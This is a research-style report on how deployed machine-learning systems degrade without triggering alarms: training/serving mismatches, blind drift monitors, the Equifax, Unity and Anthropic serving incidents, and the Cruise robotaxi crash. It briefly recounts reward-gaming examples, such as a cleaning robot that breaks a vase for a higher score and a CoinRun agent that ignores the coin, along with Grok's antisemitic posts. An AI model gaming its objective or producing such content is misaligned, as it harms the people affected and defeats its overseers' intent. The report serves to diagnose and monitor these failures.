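Some mismatches appear after launch, for example when a supplier changes a format or a table stops updating. Others exist from the first live request because the training and live pipelines process data differently. The usual test before launch does not reveal these, because developers run it on historical data that has already passed through the training pipeline. The test therefore measures f(g(e)) and does not involve the live pipeline h.

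A drift monitor that starts after launch will also miss these mismatches, because it compares later live data with an early period of live data, not with the training data. Suppose a spelling difference causes a category to be read as "unknown" in 12% of live records but in none of the training records. The monitor finds 12% in the first week and 12% in the tenth, so it reports no drift.

Google's validation system, as Zinkevich and colleagues describe it, sets separate limits on the difference between training and live data and the difference between consecutive batches. Baier and Dragiev also compare live features with the training data, for models that predict payment risk, where feedback on predictions takes a long time to arrive. Teams can also run the same events through both the training and live pipelines and compare the results record by record. According to Zinkevich, an example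 should get exactly the same result in both, and a discrepancy probably indicates an engineering error.

A mismatch that began at launch is hard to detect from sales figures and user ratings, because there is no earlier period of correct operation to compare them with. The product performs somewhat worse than it could. Zinkevich reports that when Google teams measured the consistency of their two pipelines, the results sometimes surprised them. The YouTube home page switched to recording the features that the live system had used, so that the model could train on those. The change significantly improved quality and simplified the code, which suggests that differences between the pipelines had been lowering quality for some time.

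Mismatches that arise later can still go unnoticed if they develop slowly. The Google Play app store once had a data table that had not been updated for six months, and refreshing it raised the app install rate by 2%. Zinkevich notes that such failures are more common in machine learning than in other software, because the system adjusts to the outdated table and its performance declines only gradually.

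A monitor that compares new data with a moving baseline can stop detecting even a sudden change if the change persists. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes methods used at Meta that compare each day's statistics with the average of the previous seven days. A moving baseline is useful because many quantities grow over time or vary by day of the week. But suppose the share of missing values in a feature jumps from 2% to 20% on a Monday and stays there. By the following Monday, all seven days in the baseline have 20% missing, so the difference is zero and an engineer who overlooked the first alerts would receive no more.

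### A hospital example

Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate the risk that a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. Its only input is n, the patient's number of prior admissions:

risk = sigmoid(−3 + 0.8n), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

If the estimate is above 0.3, the system alerts a nurse, who arranges follow-up care. Later, the hospital installs a new record system, which returns 0 when it cannot match an arriving patient to an existing record.

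| Prior admissions | Risk score, record matched | Alert | Risk score, record not matched | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | No | 0.05 | No |
| 1 | 0.10 | No | 0.05 | No |
| 2 | 0.20 | No | 0.05 | No |
| 3 | 0.35 | Yes | 0.05 | No |
| 4 | 0.55 | Yes | 0.05 | No |

A patient with four admissions should score 0.55, but without a match she scores 0.05 and no nurse hears about her. The score looks like a confident judgment that she is at low risk. The data also passes its checks, because the value is a whole number, within the permitted range and not blank. It is also the most common legitimate value, since most patients have no prior admissions. An alert on the share of non-blank values, which Meta's engineers were once encouraged to set up, would not go off either, because that share remains 100%.

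A statistical monitor would also have difficulty detecting the failure. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive each day, 30% of them have prior admissions, and the system fails to match 5% of records, regardless of the patient's history. Of the 300 patients with prior admissions, 15 will appear to have none, so the share of patients with no recorded admissions rises from 70% to 71.5%. That share varies from day to day by chance, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or about 1.45 percentage points, so the change is roughly one standard error. With the matching failure present, an alarm set at three standard errors above 70% would go off on about one day in 44.

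Pooling nine days of data lowers the standard error to about 0.48 points, so the expected rise is slightly more than three standard errors. By then the model has processed about 135 patients with prior admissions as if they had none. The calculation also assumes that the true share of zeros is exactly 70% every day. In a real hospital that share would vary with the season and the day of the week, quite possibly by more than 1.5 points.

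Readmission outcomes would show little sign of the error at first. Suppose the model was accurate before the change, and patients with prior admissions have a 30% risk on average. The true readmission rate among patients recorded with zero admissions would then rise from 4.7% to 5.3%, because 15 of the 715 are actually at higher risk. The hospital would need complete outcomes from about three weeks of patients to distinguish that increase from chance, and each outcome takes 30 days to arrive.

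The fault would be obvious if the record system reported failed matches, because the daily count would jump from 0 to 50 patients on the first day. But the system returns 0 instead of an error or a separate code for "unknown", so that information is lost before any monitor of the model's inputs can use it.

### How retraining hides the fault

Zinkevich recommends that teams save the features computed in live use and train on them. This removes the difference between g and h, since both now come from the same code. It also lets any later fault in the live pipeline into the training data.

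Shankar and colleagues explain how such a fault can persist at Meta. The live system logs each prediction along with its features. Every few hours or days, a job retrains the model on the latest data, holding back a small set of examples for testing. If the new model does well on those examples, it replaces the old one. Engineers often need longer than that to find and fix a bug, so the job may retrain the model on corrupted data in the meantime. The held-back examples come from the same period and are probably corrupted in the same way, so the new model can pass the test and still perform much worse in use than earlier versions.

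The hospital example shows why the test can even favor the worse model. Suppose the fault becomes total, so that every patient appears to have zero admissions, and the hospital retrains the model from scratch on those records. The input no longer varies, so the model learns nothing from it. The usual penalty on large weights would set the weight on admissions to zero, and the model would give every patient the average risk, 12.3% under the assumptions above. The old model gives every patient 4.7%. On the corrupted test data, the average loss is about 0.37 for the new model and 0.42 for the old one. If the hospital keeps whichever model has the lower loss, it would install the new one, which doesn't use admissions, the most useful fact about the patient.

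When engineers repair the record system, the model receives correct admission counts again but no longer uses them. A patient with four admissions scores 0.12 instead of 0.55. Shankar and colleagues describe the same problem in a hypothetical Facebook release in which the audio does not work. The model that ranks the news feed gets worse at first because features related to audio are wrong. It then retrains on those features, so its performance drops again when the audio returns. An engineer who sees the second drop might reasonably suspect the repair, which is complete only after the model has retrained on correct data.

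Comparing the model's loss with its loss in earlier months would probably expose a total failure like this one, but might not expose the 5% version. Blocking every doubtful retraining doesn't solve the problem either, because the model in use becomes outdated. Meta's data sets can have tens of thousands of features, and at almost any time some of these are corrupted, often without affecting accuracy. Shankar and colleagues therefore call a day's data corrupted only if a model retrained on that data performs worse afterward.

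"Moving Fast With Broken Data" found that schema validation, which checks types and permitted ranges, was necessary but not sufficient. The paper introduces GATE, a method that groups related features and compares summaries of each day's data with those of earlier days. In a case study on Instagram data, the share of alerts that were correct was on average 2.1 times as high with GATE as with the baseline method.

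### Equifax's incorrect credit scores

The clearest documented case of harm comes from Equifax, a US company that collects credit records and sells scores based on them. On March 17, 2022, it changed the code of a server that computed credit scores. The US consumer finance regulator found, in an order against the company, that some date-dependent features were then calculated from a fixed date instead of the current one (CFPB, 2025). Equifax had put "test code" into a live system. Scoring models, including FICO's, used these features and produced incorrect scores.

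This can lower an applicant's score. Suppose one feature records whether a person missed a payment in the past 24 months. For someone who missed a payment in February 2020 and applied for a loan on March 20, 2022, the correct value is "no", but counting back from a fixed date of January 1, 2022, gives "yes". Both values are permitted, and the applicant's stored record is correct. Equifax (2022) stated that the information in consumers' credit reports had not changed, so a person who checked their report would have found no error in it.

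According to the CFPB, Equifax concluded that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, and that 139,000 of them had lost 25 points or more. The company had earlier said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by at least 25 points, which is compatible with the later figure. It also said that most scores had not changed. One large bank found incorrect scores for 18% of its applicants, with an average change of 8 points, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office.

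How many people lost money is less certain. CFPB wrote that thousands may have been offered worse credit terms, while Equifax said its initial analysis indicated that only a small number might have received a different credit decision. At least some people were harmed, and National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that dozens of lenders and insurers compensated their customers and reclaimed the cost from Equifax. The company paid $725,000 to settle with New York, where it estimated that the error had lowered about 76,000 people's scores, and did not admit wrongdoing. It also paid a federal penalty of $15 million, but CFPB's case summary, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, shows that the penalty also covered failures in handling consumers' disputes, so it does not measure the harm done by the wrong scores.

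The error stayed hidden from some people longer than from others. According to a settlement with the Pennsylvania Attorney General (2024), Equifax began to investigate on March 22, five days after the change, partly corrected the problem on April 6, the date Equifax itself gave for the repair, and fully corrected it on April 8. Incorrect scores therefore kept reaching lenders for more than two weeks after the investigation began. Equifax notified lenders and insurers by that summer, but Warren's letter criticized it for failing to alert consumers. An applicant refused a loan in late March had no way to know that the score was wrong.

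In its account of the error, the CFPB does not explain how the scoring models were built. Developers generally fit credit scores of this kind to past repayment records, so the models were very probably learned from data, although they may have been much simpler than a neural network. Any type of model would have given wrong scores when its inputs described the applicant as of the wrong date. Some lenders also fed the faulty features into their own scoring models, so the error spread to systems that Equifax did not run.

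### Unity's advertising losses

Unity, which makes software for developing games and sells advertising inside them, lost far more money in the same year. In Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022), its chief executive said that a fault in the company's platform had made Audience Pinpointer, its ad-targeting tool, less accurate. He said Unity had also lost the value of some of its training data, partly because it had taken in bad data from a large customer. Unity estimated the total impact at about $110 million for 2022.

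Learned models were certainly involved, because Unity said it would have to rebuild the data and then train and improve its models before revenue recovered. It expected roughly 60% of the impact in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. The slow recovery fits the retraining loop that Shankar and colleagues describe, in which removing the bad data does not immediately restore the model.

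The case is weaker evidence about representation mismatch in particular. Unity did not disclose what was wrong with the customer's data, which could have been in the wrong format, incomplete or false. The $110 million also covers both problems and the cost of delaying new products while engineers worked on repairs. It is also unclear how long the faults went unnoticed. Revenue growth in the affected division was strong in January but slowed sharply in February and March. By May the company was installing monitoring and alerting systems for complex data problems.

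## How do changes in the way a language model is served degrade it unnoticed?

*Serving* a language model means running it for users. The serving software does the job that the live pipeline did for the hospital's risk model, turning each request into the model's input, and it also turns the model's output into a reply. A fault in either step can make the replies worse even though every request succeeds and the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same.

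### Between the weights and the user

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant for a refund. The serving software puts a *system prompt* before the message, with standing instructions such as the refund policy. Changing one line of this prompt can change every reply. The software also limits how much of the earlier conversation it includes (*context management*), because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. If the software drops the message with the order number, the model receives a shorter but still valid conversation.

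A *chat template* joins these pieces into one text, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The model learned from text with the markers in fixed places, so a missing marker is a representation mismatch. A *tokenizer* then cuts the text into words and fragments of words, called tokens, and replaces each with a number. An extra space can produce different numbers for the same sentence. Developers rarely see this step because, as OpenAI notes, models usually run behind an interface that accepts text and hides the tokens.

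The hardware then computes a probability for every possible next token, and the result depends on *numerical precision*, which is how many digits the hardware keeps for each number. Many models use bf16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. In bf16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different results. Some providers also *quantize* the weights, storing them with fewer bits to save money and time.

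Finally, *sampling code* picks the next token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them. The code divides the scores by a setting called *temperature*, as temperature scaling does. For scores of 2, 0 and 0, a temperature of 0.5 raises the leading probability from 79% to 96%. *Top-p sampling* keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability such as 0.99. When the text is complete, a *parser* extracts any tool calls from it.

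A wrong setting at any of these steps may not cause an error, because the model accepts any sequence of valid tokens and the sampling code accepts any list of probabilities.

### A broken chat template

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM, a widely used serving program. Kimi K2 is an *open-weight* model, so anyone can download and serve it. On 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The engineer's first attempt produced 218.

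The main cause was a missing marker that opens the assistant's turn. As a security measure, vLLM passes a template only the settings that the template's code lists by name. The setting that adds this marker was not listed, so vLLM discarded it without an error, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it to a list, and the template printed the list's code into the conversation. The parser also discarded otherwise valid calls that the model labeled in the form "search:2", because it required labels such as "functions.search:2".

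After repairs to the template, the number of valid tool calls rose to about 1,000, though 318 of 1,325 attempted calls still failed validation. The account gives the repaired version's overall success rate as 99.925%, because 3,997 of the 4,000 requests completed. The outcomes it lists for the broken version also add up to 3,997, so a dashboard of completed requests would have shown no difference.

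Some differences in the input are harmless. The team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compared the tokens sent to the model by versions of its software from several months (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). The team found two extra newline characters around the description of the available tools. Further analysis showed no effect on performance, so an alert for every changed token would have raised a false alarm.

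### Anthropic's three bugs of August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) is the most detailed public account of serving faults. Anthropic develops the Claude models and runs them on three kinds of chip. The postmortem describes three bugs that overlapped in August and early September.

On August 5, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 began going to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming feature, a context window of one million tokens. At first, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more short requests to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and some had many because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. On Amazon's cloud platform,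 the share peaked at 0.18%. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, although the fix took longer to reach other companies' platforms. The postmortem does not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests.

On August 25, a faulty configuration on servers with Google's TPU chips began occasionally giving a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A reply in English might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the configuration change on September 2. In a status notice, which the software developer Simon Willison reprinted, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 was degraded for some requests from August 25 to 28, a period of 56.5 hours.

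The remaining bug was in the sampling code. Claude's models computed next-token probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in 32 bits, so the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Because of this mismatch in precision, operations that should have picked the same token as most probable sometimes picked different ones, and the most probable token could be dropped from consideration altogether.

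As a simplified example, suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4009. One operation computes this maximum in 32 bits, and another keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least as high. In bf16, 0.4009 rounds down to 0.4004, so the second operation discards the most probable token.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at a temperature of zero, when the model should always choose it, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, it deployed new sampling code that fixed a precision problem and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also hidden a fault in *approximate top-k*, a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. The method is supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable of these, but it returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations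 and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together).

The same prompt could therefore work once and fail the next time. The bug's behavior also changed with the operations that ran before or after it, and with whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5, found user reports about Opus 3 consistent with it, and could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4. The company switched to an exact method, which was only slightly slower.

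### Why the usual checks missed the bugs

Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations before a release and deploys changes first to a small "canary" group. The evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, an agent that writes a syntax error may see the error message and fix the code, so the task still counts as a success.

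Noise in evaluation scores can also hide a fault that affects few requests. If a model normally solves 80% of a benchmark's 500 tasks, its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of them fail, the score drops by only 0.64 points. The benchmark would need about 35,000 tasks for that drop to equal three standard errors. At the 16% peak, the drop would be 12.8 points and easy to detect, but only if the benchmark's requests were routed the same way as users' requests. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Rare faults are also hard to detect in a canary group, because a small group produces few affected requests.

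Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers lacked the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs. The reports they had were confusing because each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

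At least part of this blindness was incidental, in Bajaj's terms. For instance, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process after the corruption bug, but it could have done so earlier.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes problems that came from the product software around the model. Claude Code, a coding agent, normally keeps the model's written reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. On March 26, Anthropic released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper and faster.

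Because of a bug, the software instead cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared. Claude kept working but became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. The altered requests also no longer matched the stored copies used to avoid reprocessing repeated input, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

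The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the software displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

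On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects on a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. That figure is at best a rough guide to the damage, since it comes from the one evaluation that revealed the problem.

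A third change was a deliberate trade-off. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium and told users in the product. In its tests, the medium setting had produced slightly worse results with much shorter waits.

### Who noticed first

| Change | Where it occurred | Start and main repair | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Request routing | August 5 to September 4, 2025 | Worse answers, repeatedly for some users |
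| Corrupted output | Token generation | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Foreign characters, syntax errors |
| Top-k error | Sampling code | Late August to September 4–12, 2025 | Inconsistent quality |
| Less reasoning | Default setting | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Seemed less intelligent |
| Erased reasoning | Context management | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition |
| Length limit | System prompt | April 16 to April 20, 2026 | Worse code |

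In both episodes, users reported the problems first. Complaints began in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late that month. In early March 2026 it began looking into further reports, and again neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong. An internal evaluation did expose the effect of the length limit, but only after complaints had prompted the investigation.

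At OpenAI, too, public complaints about Codex increased in the autumn of 2025 while the company's main product metrics and its employees' experience showed no immediate sign of trouble. According to Tibo, the team found several small faults. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and results declined when the software repeatedly summarized a long conversation to save space. A bug in the code that forces output into a required format produced token sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and made the model switch languages mid-sentence. This affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

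However, the team found no single large cause and noted that users were connecting Codex to more tools than before. More complaints therefore do not prove that the serving software has become worse.

Complaints also depend on somebody reading the output. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user saying that lower quality is obvious in interactive work but goes unnoticed in automated pipelines until "3 tasks downstream". Saved logs can partly make up for the lack of a reader. The article also describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the agent had shifted from researching before it edited toward editing first.

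### One model, many providers

Customers of hosting companies usually choose an open-weight model by name, but companies can serve the same model differently. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, runs such models itself with the developer's recommended settings and compares each provider's accuracy with that reference. In August 2026, some providers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a test of tool calls, compared with 37% for the reference. Some providers of another model, GLM-5.2, cut replies off before the model had finished reasoning, and the most restrictive scored half the reference or less on hard academic questions. However, most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

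In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 providers of the OpenAI model. The table shows six of them.

| Provider | Accuracy relative to the reference | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Google Vertex | 78% | 0.0% |
| Together AI | 81% | 7.3% |
| Groq | 90% | 4.7% |
| DeepInfra | 98% | 31.6% |
| CoreWeave | 100% | 11.9% |
| Crusoe | 100% | 0.0% |

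A customer who monitored only failed requests would consider Google Vertex as good as Crusoe and DeepInfra by far the worst. Differences of a few points may be due to chance, and one provider scored 104%. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* explains that the scores are dated snapshots. A provider can change its settings the next day. Willison's (2025) *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* had already reported surprising gaps between providers on a mathematics test in August 2025, the month OpenAI released the model.

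Moonshot investigated odd benchmark scores for its models and found that many came from wrong sampling settings. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* adds that the company tested various providers and found a "widespread" difference between their services and its own. Moonshot sells access to its models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it has published most of its tests for others to run. The tests include long mathematics problems because short benchmarks can miss the damage from quantization.

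Error messages can also be unreliable. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, list incorrect status codes and empty error messages among the ways a provider's interface can fail while nominally supporting a standard. They work for the company whose service supplied the data, and they did not measure answer quality.

### When training and serving software disagree

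Serving software can also damage a model during training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. To save time, developers usually generate the answers with a fast inference engine and compute the updates with a separate training engine. Both engines load the same weights, but *QaRL* (2026) explains that they can produce different results for the same query because they often use different low-level programs for the same operations.

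*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the mismatch on a token as δ = log π_train − log π_rollout, where π_train and π_rollout are the token's probabilities under the training and inference engines. The average difference was small, but for a few tokens it was close to 1, so one probability was about 2.7 times the other. In one sentence, the most likely next word differed between the two engines.

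To isolate the effect, the experimenters built an inference engine that matches the training engine exactly, then trained the same 30-billion-parameter model once with an ordinary inference engine and once with the matching one. The score on held-out mathematics problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280 with the ordinary engine, but reached 0.534 with the matching engine. Only the engine differed between the runs, which is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can ruin training.

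In another experiment, with a smaller model, a standard monitor did not detect the start of a similar failure. The training reward fell from about 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, while the KL divergence, the usual estimate of how far each update moves the model, stayed close to that of the healthy run. In this setup, the estimate compares the training engine's new probabilities with its old ones, so it leaves out the engine that generated the answers. An engineer watching the reward would have seen that something was wrong but could not have identified the cause from it.

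Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why the damage is uneven. If p is the training engine's probability for a token and ε is the difference between the two engines' log-odds, the ratio of the two probabilities is

k = p + (1 − p)·exp(ε)

The same disagreement distorts an uncertain token much more than a confident one. For ε = 1, k is about 2.55 when p is 0.1, but only about 1.02 when p is 0.99. The problem is worse in *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which ones the token goes through.

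Multiplying each update by k corrects the mismatch on average, but a few extreme tokens can then dominate training. Yu and colleagues instead cap the ratio, more tightly for confident tokens. On each of the three models they tested, their method had the highest average score of the methods they compared. A mismatch during training changes the model's weights, which a routing error does not, so repairing the engine afterward would not restore the model.

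### Evidence of harm

The two Anthropic postmortems document worse answers and exhausted usage limits, but no injury or major loss. In the Claude Code episode, the nearest thing to serious harm is a warning, reported by Nolan, that inexperienced developers might put serious defects into live software without noticing. It came from Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec and said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan gives few details of how the team measured this and reports no resulting accident.

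A change outside the weights has caused documented harm in at least one case. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed an update that introduced "deprecated code". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* gives xAI's own explanation that an outdated instruction had slipped into the system prompt and led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. The posts were public and people noticed them quickly. The Claude bugs stayed hidden for weeks, so a serving fault could perhaps cause harm as serious as Grok's and also go unnoticed that long, but this is an inference from separate cases.

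## How can a vehicle or robot hurt someone and register nothing wrong?

A vehicle or robot moves by itself, so it can injure someone before anyone reads a log or files a complaint, whereas a language model's bad reply usually does harm only after somebody acts on it. Preventing the injury usually requires the machine itself to detect the danger and respond. A sensor has to pick up some sign of it, the software has to recognize what that sign means, and the rules or objective that select the next action have to give it enough weight.

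Suppose a warehouse robot reverses toward a worker's foot. If no sensor covers the floor behind the robot, the danger is *unsensed*. If a rear camera captures the foot but the software labels it as packaging, the danger is *unrecognized*. If the software labels the foot correctly but the robot's objective penalizes only delays and damage to shelves, the danger is *uncounted*. In each case, the robot finishes its delivery and logs a success.

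The two failures need different repairs. A second rear camera might help the robot that cannot sense the foot, but not the one whose objective leaves out feet. Real incidents often involve both failures.

### Harm that the objective leaves out

Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to do its job. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for reaching the far side of a room and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes four steps and goes through the vase, for a score of 6. The route around it takes six steps, for a score of 4. Unless the designers subtract more than 2 points for a broken vase, the robot gets its best score by breaking it. A developer who monitors the score would see the highest possible value, even if the robot's camera had a perfect view of the vase.

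Even when training rewards the right thing, a machine can learn a different goal that happened to earn the same reward, a failure called *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs to the right, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the experimenters put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully, but it usually ran to the end and ignored the coin. The experimenters noticed because they were counting coins, but an agent in use typically receives no reward, so nothing inside it would register the miss.

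Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to collect it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues later favored training levels on which the agent fell furthest short of the best achievable score. These are often the rare levels where the intended goal and the learned goal require different actions. In small grid worlds, this method was more robust than choosing levels at random, but it did not always work. It also requires levels that separate the two goals, and designers may not have thought of the situations that would do this on public roads.

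### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, knocked her into the path of a driverless car, and fled. The driverless car, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. It had no passengers, no safety driver and no remote supervisor watching it continuously. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events from an investigation report that Cruise had commissioned, which included a technical analysis.

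| Seconds before (−) or after the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is moving at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and soon stops in the Nissan's lane; the robotaxi has reached 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses track of her and afterward identifies her only intermittently |
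| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph; the software classifies this as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the car's motion |
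| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded driving mode |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to its final stop |

The robotaxi's software had tracked the pedestrian for half a minute before she entered the crosswalk. The car kept accelerating while she crossed its lane because a learned model predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the higher speed left less time to respond when she came back. Koopman adds that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

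About five seconds before the robotaxi's impact, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but it did not check whether the two might collide. In the terms used above, this danger was sensed but unrecognized. After the Nissan hit her in full view of the robotaxi's camera, the robotaxi continued at about the same speed.

The robotaxi could still have avoided her when she entered the lane. It was traveling at 18.4 mph, or 27 feet per second. Hard braking on a dry road would stop a car at that speed in roughly 14 feet, which leaves about a quarter of a second for the brakes to respond. The technical analysis also concluded that braking at that moment would have prevented contact. Instead, the car sped up slightly for another half second. The software then detected that something occupied the road ahead and, as designed, braked in case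 the unidentified obstacle was a person, but by then it was too late to prevent contact.

The errors after the impact did more to make the failure silent. The pedestrian was so close to the bumper that the car's body largely hid her from its lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The collision-detection software relied on poor tracking information from just before the impact and wrongly identified the collision as a side impact. A wide-angle camera on the left had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

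The car was programmed to respond to a side impact by pulling out of traffic and reaching a *minimal risk condition*, the industry term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. It began pulling over a twentieth of a second after stopping. An error in the car's map also contributed to the movement. According to the report, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet if the spinning wheel had not triggered the degraded mode, which gradually slowed it to a stop. The software treated the wheel slip as a problem with the car's motion and never identified a person underneath.

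Investigators found no hardware or software failure, so the crash is an example of functional insufficiency. The harmful maneuver was the car's safety response. An extra alarm might not have helped, because monitors in automated vehicles often trigger a fallback such as pulling over. That fallback would have moved the car in the same way, with the pedestrian still under it.

Cruise employees called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". They had a point about the first impact, since a human driver might well have hit her too. According to the technical analysis, however, an attentive human would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman argues that a car that has just hit an unidentified object, and is treating it as a possible person, should at least wait for a remote operator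 before moving. He suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to pull over quickly because its stranded robotaxis had been heavily criticized for blocking traffic. A short wait would have blocked a lane for slightly longer, which seems minor after a collision.

Remote operators connected within about five seconds. They saw the pedestrian on the hood in a slightly delayed video and could hear the bumps, but the car was already pulling over, and it was too late to stop the dragging from starting. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team classified it as a minor collision. The first unambiguous internal message that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath came more than six hours after the crash, and regulators learned this even later.

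Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes the remedy in *Automated Driving System* (2025), which closed its investigation. Cruise said that with the new software, the car would have stayed where it was on October 2. The remedy as described changes what the car does when the software has misunderstood a collision, and it does not depend on recognizing a trapped person. Changing that response is probably easier to get right than recognizing every position in which a person might end up.

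The investigation also examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians. Five involved a collision with a pedestrian, and three of those caused an injury. In all five the car had taken avoiding action, so these reports are not evidence that Cruise's cars generally failed to respond to people ahead of them. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025. By then Cruise had gone out of business and had no systems operating on public roads.

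### Tesla's monitor for poor visibility

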